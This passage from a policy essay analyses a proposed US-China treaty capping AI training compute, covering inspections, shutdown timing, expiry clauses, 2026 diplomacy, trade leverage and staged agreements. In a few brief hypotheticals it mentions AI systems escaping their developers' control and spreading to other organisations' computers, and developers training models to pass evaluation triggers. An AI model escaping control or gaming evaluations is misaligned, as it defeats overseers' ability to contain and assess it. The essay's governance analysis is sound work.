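That requires p to be at least 32%. The payoffs are invented, but they illustrate that inspectors can deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it. At 32%, however, a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Carrying out the threat would also bring back the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Leaving enforcement to national governments

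Under the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, each government acts on the findings of the safety institutes without answering to a council of great powers. An international institution might carry out inspections, which Scholefield and colleagues think could reduce suspicion between states.

A government can act quickly against a company on its own territory because it already has courts and police. Leaving enforcement to national governments also avoids giving the United States and China formal authority over other countries. But if an American institute approved a dangerous American model, or the US government ignored the institute's warning, no higher authority could order a pause.

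The institutes would also need new powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that none of the safety institutes it covers, including those of the United Kingdom, Japan, Korea, France and Canada, can enforce anything. Under a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues review, an international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would penalize the rest by restricting trade in AI products with them. That could hurt a small country badly, but it would affect the United States or China much less, since they make most of the leading products.

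Under either design, an international inspectorate could have the power to order a short stop, such as 72 hours, that the suspect could not veto. The great powers might accept that more readily than a court that could find them guilty, because governments would still make the final decision.

### Lessons from weapons inspection

Wasil and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing dual-use technologies* that inspections were crucial to the effectiveness of nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and they think this allowed some members to break it. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating that convention, and Russia accuses the United States of the same. Without agreed inspections, neither side has a good way to prove its accusations or refute those against it.

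The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request an inspection of any site in another member's territory. Scher and colleagues based their challenge inspections on this right, but theirs are much weaker against a Council member because they require consensus in the Council. Drafters could reverse the rule so that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

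Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed the danger of looking mainly at declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calls it a near miss. No non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was previously known to have got far with a secret programme. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material. Baker is fairly optimistic about AI, arguing that, with preparation, a treaty on very large training runs would mostly face problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved. But governments had time to strengthen nuclear inspections after Iraq, and they might not have time to fix an AI treaty after a similar near miss.

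In North Korea, the inspectors' suspicions did not lead to compliance. The IAEA used intelligence from its members to demand a special inspection over undeclared plutonium production. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reversed that decision, and left in 2003. Many of the treaty's members don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the UN sanctions that followed didn't end the programme.

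Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on withdrawal. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still face force if it worked towards superintelligence. A government determined to leave would probably refuse to give up its chips, so they also mention stronger options, such as kill switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no hardware is yet good enough to enforce a treaty this way. Either country could also misuse a kill switch in an unrelated crisis.

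Great powers have left treaties too. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations in the second case. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, and accused the United States of breaking it. In the last two cases, an unresolved accusation weakened or ended the treaty, and neither country was penalized under its terms.

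### Stopping a run before it finishes

A country that wants a nuclear weapon has to produce highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, seal and remove. AI chips can switch from serving customers to prohibited training almost at once, and the trained model is much harder to remove than nuclear material. *The Closing Window* puts the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training normally leaves copies on many machines, and no known method can prove to another state that a developer has deleted them all. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so governments that shut down the cluster after the run have probably acted too late.

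Chips have some advantages for an enforcer. They need constant electricity, so inspectors can stop them by cutting the power, without damaging them. They also become obsolete within years, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands, so a country cut off from new chips gradually falls behind.

The table shows how much training different clusters could do before somebody stopped them. The six-day column assumes that the accused state takes the full five days to explain itself, the Council approves an inspection immediately, and the host opens the site 24 hours later.

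| H100-equivalents | In 24 hours | In 6 days | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |

With monthly inspections, the owner of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP between two visits. Even under the six-day procedure, such an owner could do more than twenty times the training that Scher and colleagues permit. The procedure is fast enough for a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would have done only a fifth of a prohibited run by the time inspectors arrived.

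Large declared sites therefore need continuous monitoring, and someone on site needs advance authority to cut the power. Stopping a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents before it reaches half the cap leaves 3.5 hours for detection, decision and shutdown if the cap is 10^24 FLOP, 35 hours if it is 10^25, and two weeks if it is 10^26. Under the lowest cap, there would be no time to consult Washington and Beijing. The power monitors that researchers tested in 2026 can raise an alarm within seconds or minutes, so most of the delay would come from people deciding what to do.

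Those monitors also raise false alarms, perhaps several a day at one site. A sensible standing order would first pause the work for about an hour while inspectors examined it, and would require more evidence for a longer pause. The site's owner would want compensation for mistaken pauses, and the parties would have to agree in advance which services, such as those used by hospitals, must stay on.

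A rival government has more time to respond than an inspector, but Gan argues that it loses some of that time as a pause continues. In Gan's model, a country starts six months behind the leader and secretly keeps developing AI while the leader pauses. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The time shrinks because the gap in ability stays the same while the cheating country gets more chips. If the leader took ten months to discover the cheating, it would still be ahead in the first case but not in the other two.

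Gan's model treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But the leader could still restart and reach the most advanced AI first, so a rival's secret advance matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, such as for a cyberattack.

### When to relax the limit

An agreement to limit training compute needs a way to end as well as a way to respond to violations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only explain how an unhappy member can leave. The paper then grades possible conditions for raising a compute cap.

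| Condition | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
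| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A "medium" rating seems too high for an absence of incidents. As Finke acknowledges, a good record with restricted models is weak evidence about stronger ones, and somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents deliberately.

Progress in safety is the criterion most closely tied to the danger, but it is hard to test. In one experiment that Finke cites, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the private test would have relaxed its limit too early.

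Scher and colleagues suggest a combination of conditions for relaxing the limit: years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls against misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They leave the details open. Their proposed agreement would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years.

Finke recommends a five-year restriction. At the start, the parties would create an organisation to work out conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties would have to accept them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Ideally, the cap would rise in steps as the conditions were met.

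A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members could respond if an outsider began to build one. Scher and colleagues require twelve months. Four months' notice would give little protection if the United States or China withdrew, because each already has large data centres.

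The five-year plan resembles the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which states agreed to study the problem before agreeing on cuts. In Finke's version, however, the restrictions apply from the start, and only the conditions for lifting them come later. This seems sensible, since nobody can yet write good conditions, and researchers would learn more about the restrictions while they were in force.

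### Expiry dates and automatic changes

A simple sunset clause, which ends the limit on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, is easier to write and guarantees nervous governments an exit. But the limit could end before AI had become safer. Developers who expected it to lapse could stockpile chips and prepare large training runs to start the day after it ended.

Finke's plan has some of the same weakness. The limit ends if the parties agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait. Deadlock has the opposite effect under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because a single Council member can keep the limit in place indefinitely. Making Finke's two-year extension automatic would weaken the incentive to block an agreement without binding any party indefinitely.

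Five years may also be longer than an agreement can last. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile for at least one side after 18.9 months, because faster catch-up makes adequate monitoring too expensive. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These periods depend on invented payoffs and on compute doubling every six months, so a limit on chip production could lengthen them considerably.

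A fixed cap would also become less restrictive as training methods improved. If efficiency rose three- to sixfold a year, as assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP after five years would match a run of between 2.4 × 10^26 and 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. The five-year period would therefore need either restrictions on research or scheduled cuts to the cap.

Cuts to the cap can happen automatically, without a vote, but each increase is better left to a deliberate decision. A schedule of cuts needs only dates and an estimated rate of progress, and if the estimate is too high, the main harm is a delay to useful models. An automatic increase would need a test to trigger it, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would train their models to pass.

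The increases should also be small enough to learn from. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in three tenfold steps would let evaluators study the models from each step before the next increase. If a step turned out to be a mistake, the parties could lower the cap again, but they could not verify that every copy of the models trained under the higher cap had been deleted.

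## Getting the United States, China and others to agree

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits training compute. The United States and China have begun talking about AI, but the talks include no commitment to slow its development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### Where diplomacy stands

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation on AI followed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, a news report in Hong Kong's The Standard. There, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit,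 but Washington at first issued no matching statement.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September added a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Their accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had defined which incidents would count. Two months later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side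 could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement is about how armed forces use AI, so it would not limit the size of the models either country trains.

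The two governments had planned the next round of the dialogue for November but had announced no separate date by the 17th. A column published on the 24th described it as still to come. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United Nations has also avoided limits. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess research without prescribing policy, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only non-military AI. They could help governments agree on evidence and definitions, but they have no power to inspect data centres or restrict training runs.

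### What the two governments say they want

Chinese officials speak mainly of cooperation and human control. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries could together guard against the misuse of AI. Vice-President Han Zheng told the UN that governments should take a "people-centered approach" and develop AI for good. In November Xi said both countries should ensure AI always stays under human control, according to a headline in the Chinese business publication Caixin.

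None of these statements mentions a compute cap, and a government could endorse all of them while building ever larger models. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, Chinese leaders and state media described the warnings as fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage. Their tone has softened since. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) had already called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

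Bessent has been clearer about what the United States won't give up. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that in May Bessent called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance" and said he did not want to stifle innovation. He does want the two governments to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue does not list that topic.

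The first round of talks under this arrangement took place alongside trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent, who has led on AI for the American side, is also its tariff negotiator. This makes it easier to trade a concession on AI for one on another issue, but a tariff dispute could also interrupt the safety talks.

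### America's lead and China's refusal to stay second

Many American officials see chips as their country's main advantage, and a treaty could make that advantage permanent. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that, even after nearly going to war over Cuba in 1962, Washington and Moscow took more than ten years to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets.

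It would probably be best to give the United States and China the same cap on compute per training run instead of freezing their shares of the world's chips. China already has enough chips to reach any of the proposed caps within a month. China would find it much harder to accept a division of future chip production based on past deliveries, which would give the United States about seven times as much as China.

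Under an equal ceiling, the United States would still have far more compute than China for serving customers and running experiments. But it would lose the chance to use that compute to train a much larger model than China can, which is what Bessent wants to protect. To accept this, an American president would have to believe that the largest models were dangerous enough to be worth giving up.

### Using trade restrictions to get a deal

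Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, believe China will never accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to threaten to "throttle" China with trade restrictions to obtain a deal that limits both countries. The threat would give China a reason to sign, because refusing would also be costly.

Whether China would agree to a limit depends on what its leaders think will happen if they refuse. If they expect to catch up in a few years under current trade conditions, they lose something by agreeing to slow down. An equal limit looks better if they expect a refusal to bring restrictions that leave them further behind. But the prospect of restrictions would persuade them only if they also expect the restrictions to end once they comply.

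Such a threat has worked before, when economic pressure led China to accept intrusive inspections. For years Chinese authorities kept American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly by citing state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove those companies from American exchanges if inspectors were shut out for three years in a row. Chinese regulators signed an agreement in August 2022, and that December the American audit regulator announced that it had complete access for the first time. However, governments care much less about stock-market listings than about their military strength.

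The most obvious threat is to cut off China's access to American chips, but it may be a weak one. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that China's plan to build its own supply chain began long before the American restrictions. The Chinese government has signalled that customers will have to keep using Huawei's products. Bessent himself reports a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China may buy with a licence. He thinks China's own chips are many years behind. If he is right, losing access to American chips would still hurt China, but it already seems willing to go without some of them.

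China can also retaliate. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption already shapes American policy and gives Beijing leverage. China dominates the processing of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors and electronics, and restricted their export during the 2025 trade dispute. A threat to cut off trade could therefore cause shortages in both countries before it led to a treaty.

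A promise to lift restrictions may be harder to make believable than the threat of them. If Congress passed the AI Overwatch Act, for instance, then for at least 18 months no president could offer China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in return for signing an agreement. The two governments have also kept AI out of their main trade bargain. CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* explains that their new Board of Trade covers "non-sensitive goods", not advanced chips, AI or export controls.

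Threats could also confirm the Chinese suspicion that pacing is a plan to hold China back. Goldstein and Salib are right that an appeal to shared danger is unlikely to be enough by itself. A package specifying in advance which restrictions would end, and at what stage of compliance, would have a better chance than a threat alone. Congress would need to write an exception into its export laws to allow those restrictions to end.

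### Secrecy and the fear of a sudden breakout

Each government will want to hide its military work, and companies will want to hide their training methods. Checks that give foreign inspectors only a pass or a fail would protect most of these secrets, but they require equipment that both sides trust, so that equipment is a natural subject for early cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of joint research could advance dangerous abilities, leak sensitive information or give a partner the means to do harm. It finds that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

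Military data centres are the hardest case. The parties could limit inspections there to counting chips and checking the speed of the connections between the chips. If they exempted these sites, each would suspect the others of using them to train prohibited models.

A related fear is that one side will comply for a while, then break out and train a much larger model before the other can respond. With the chips it had at the end of 2025, China would need 26 days to do 10^27 FLOP. A fleet seven times as large would need less than four days. China therefore has more reason to fear a rapid breakout, although American politicians talk mostly about Chinese cheating.

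The slow connections between pods described earlier are a promising answer, because a cheat would have to rewire the data centre before starting a large run, and on-site inspectors would notice. The side with more chips might have to accept such connections at a larger share of its sites, which would bring the two breakout times closer. American companies would resist this because faster connections have many lawful uses.

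### What past verification suggests

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive checks. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that anyone designing limits on AI study this episode. The article considers monitoring training compute the most straightforward option, because data centres and their power sources are visible and an agreement could require records from them. A further step would be to use chips that can prove how they have been used without disclosing how a model was trained.

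The same thing could happen with AI. Negotiators might agree on very large training runs at known sites, which are easy to check, and leave out military projects and small clusters. Such a treaty could still be worth having. The 1963 treaty was, because it ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, even though underground testing went on for decades.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and European authors, draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify. It begins by turning broad goals into specific claims that somebody can check. For example, an inspector can't test "We develop AI responsibly" but can test "this site did no training run above 10^26 FLOP in March".

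They discuss three complementary ways of checking such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The methods described earlier fit these headings fairly well. Inspections and audits are forms of oversight, cryptographic proofs can show that a computation took place as declared, and meters or network devices monitor the infrastructure. It is important to use several together because each has a different weakness. An inspector can be misled, a proof covers only the work that the owner declares, and a meter doesn't show what code is running.

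Shih and colleagues say that these methods vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with authorities and industry. Experiments so far suggest that inspectors could soon count chips and read power meters at declared sites. Proofs for a full frontier training run, and hardware that can withstand tampering by a state, are not yet feasible. The paper's authorship is encouraging because it shows that specialists from both countries can discuss verification in detail, though none of them can commit a government.

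### Countries outside the deal

A limit that applied only to the United States and China would encourage companies to build data centres elsewhere, and Stargate UAE already has enough chips to exceed any of the proposed caps. But most such sites depend on American chips, so the United States could allow their sale only to countries in the treaty. China would have to apply the same condition to Huawei's exports. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) relies on a coalition led by these two countries largely for this reason.

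Inspectors would have to enter TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced the same difficulty with nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the agency, but the agency inspects its reactors under an arrangement that also involves the United States. A similar arrangement could work for chip factories.

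Governments other than those of the United States and China own few AI chips and want many more, so they could see a cap as a way for two rich powers to stop others from catching up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar objection by recognising every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. A compute treaty could offer access to a shared, monitored cluster. A cluster with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete twelve training runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year, while few countries have trained even one model that large. The chips would cost about $310 million.

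China already presents itself as a partner to developing countries. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping them build AI capacity, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. If the United States offered only restrictions, many governments might prefer China's version of AI governance. They would also want a vote on the rules. The strictest draft agreement would let the United States and China change the rules for everybody, and countries such as India and Brazil seem unlikely to accept that permanently.

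### Antitrust law and company revenue

Competing companies can't simply agree to slow down AI development, because American antitrust law prohibits many agreements between them that restrict output or innovation, even when the companies say they acted for the public good.

The clearest way to avoid antitrust liability is for a law to set the limit, because a company that obeys a government order has not formed a cartel. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may offer a faster route. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence, but officials would have to find that a slowdown served that purpose. A private agreement without such protection would be legally risky and would bind only the companies that joined.

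Revenue is a harder problem. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and citing a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who buy shares on the prospect of that market expect better models.

Under a cap, companies could still sell their existing models, and final training runs use only a small share of their compute. The leading company would still lose some of its advantage, because rivals could reach the same ceiling and compete on price. If the limit started for everyone at the same time, companies would at least not have to fear losing customers to a competitor that kept scaling up. That fear is also why companies that favour pacing ask governments to act rather than stopping on their own.

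### Who supports a slowdown and who opposes it

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools that would let humanity deliberately pace automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate cap. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, amodo explains that verification would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that methods of controlling AI need time more than chips, energy or money, and that the two governments can create that time together.

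Trump first dismissed fears of extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg quoted Trump as opposing "any form of robust regulation", although he also said that AI's bad elements needed careful management. His main reason is that the United States could lose its lead under such rules. This is a strong argument against limiting only the United States, but a much weaker one against a verified limit on both countries.

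Amodei followed the September essay with one in November that outlined a law for frontier developers. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called this proposal "regulatory capture". The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules its smaller competitors will struggle to afford. Governments can test this by checking which companies a rule would affect. Requiring expensive audits at 10^25 FLOP could well hurt start-ups, but a ban above 10^27 would fall almost entirely on the largest companies, including Anthropic.

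Karpf has a similar suspicion but comes from the opposite political direction. Writing in September about the first essay, he accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own supervision, and says the essay's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, but evaluators invited in by a company have neither advantage. If the company pays them well, they depend on it, and if they earn a fifth of what its staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

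This is a good objection to voluntary pacing, and it strengthens the case for a public limit with government-paid inspectors. Karpf prefers tougher public enforcement, including by the Federal Trade Commission.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question whether slowing AI should be the priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine its effects, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience could include repairing software faster or screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. A country can take these measures without China's consent, and they also help against models people have already downloaded.

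The disagreement is about how much harm a new model could do before institutions adapt. If the worst outcomes unfold over years, building resilience is better than pursuing a treaty that could take just as long to negotiate. Resilience offers much less protection against a system that improves itself quickly and escapes control. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. Someone who does expect superintelligence would want a compute limit as well as resilience.

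### An agreement in stages

The two governments are nowhere near a binding cap, but they could take smaller steps that would be useful even if no cap followed.

| Stage | What the two countries would do | What they would need first |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Agree how to count training compute and which incidents to report | Technical staff and a contact point on each side |
| Reporting | Tell each other about very large training runs | National laws that make companies report to their own government |
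| Joint tests | Try out verification equipment at one site in each country | Equipment that both sides have examined, and sites without secrets |
| Trial limit | Stay below a high cap for a year or two | Chip registries, resident inspectors and authority to stop a run |
| Binding limit | Accept a treaty with penalties and a procedure for changing the cap | Ratification, and membership of other countries with chips or factories |

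Definitions are the obvious place to begin, because the incident channel needs them anyway. The governments could agree, for example, to report any AI system that escapes its developer's control and enters another organisation's computers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited sharing of information about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Official talks could cover the sensitive parts, and meetings between non-government experts the rest. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, would likewise start with non-sensitive technical information.

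An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, as Gilad Abiri points out in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next", 2026). Abiri proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would fit well with Bessent's wish to compare tests, and it could lead naturally to reports of large training runs. But the United States has had no general federal reporting rule since Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. American companies don't have to give their government these figures, so it can't give China reliable ones.

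Joint tests would show whether verification works against someone trying to cheat. Each country could hide prohibited training among ordinary work at its test site and challenge the other to find it. If inspectors found three hidden runs out of three, they could be 95% confident that their chance of catching one was above 32%, the level that deters cheating in Gan's model. To be equally confident that the chance was at least 95%, they would have to find 59 out of 59. Real cheats would have better hiding places than a test site, so the detection rate in tests would be an upper bound on the real one. The tests would still be far better evidence than the small laboratory experiments of 2026.

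A trial limit of 10^27 FLOP would have two advantages. Most frontier developers could continue much as before, and a secret run of that size would normally need a site large enough for satellites to find. Because the limit would restrict little, its main use would be to establish inspectors, registries and habits of compliance before the parties tried a lower limit that required much more trust.

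Trump could accept a trial limit without Congress if existing law let the government enforce it, but the next president could abandon it as easily. A treaty would last longer but would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Other countries would probably wait to see whether the trial held before giving up anything themselves, but a lower cap could work only if it covered their factories and data centres too.

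Each stage also takes time, during which training methods keep improving. If definitions and reporting took a year and joint tests another two, a training run of 10^27 FLOP could by then achieve what would take between 2.7 × 10^28 and 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP today. Governments could shorten the delay by funding the tests now, while diplomats argue about definitions. Neither country would have to commit to a limit to take part, and both would learn how much of the other's compliance they could check.
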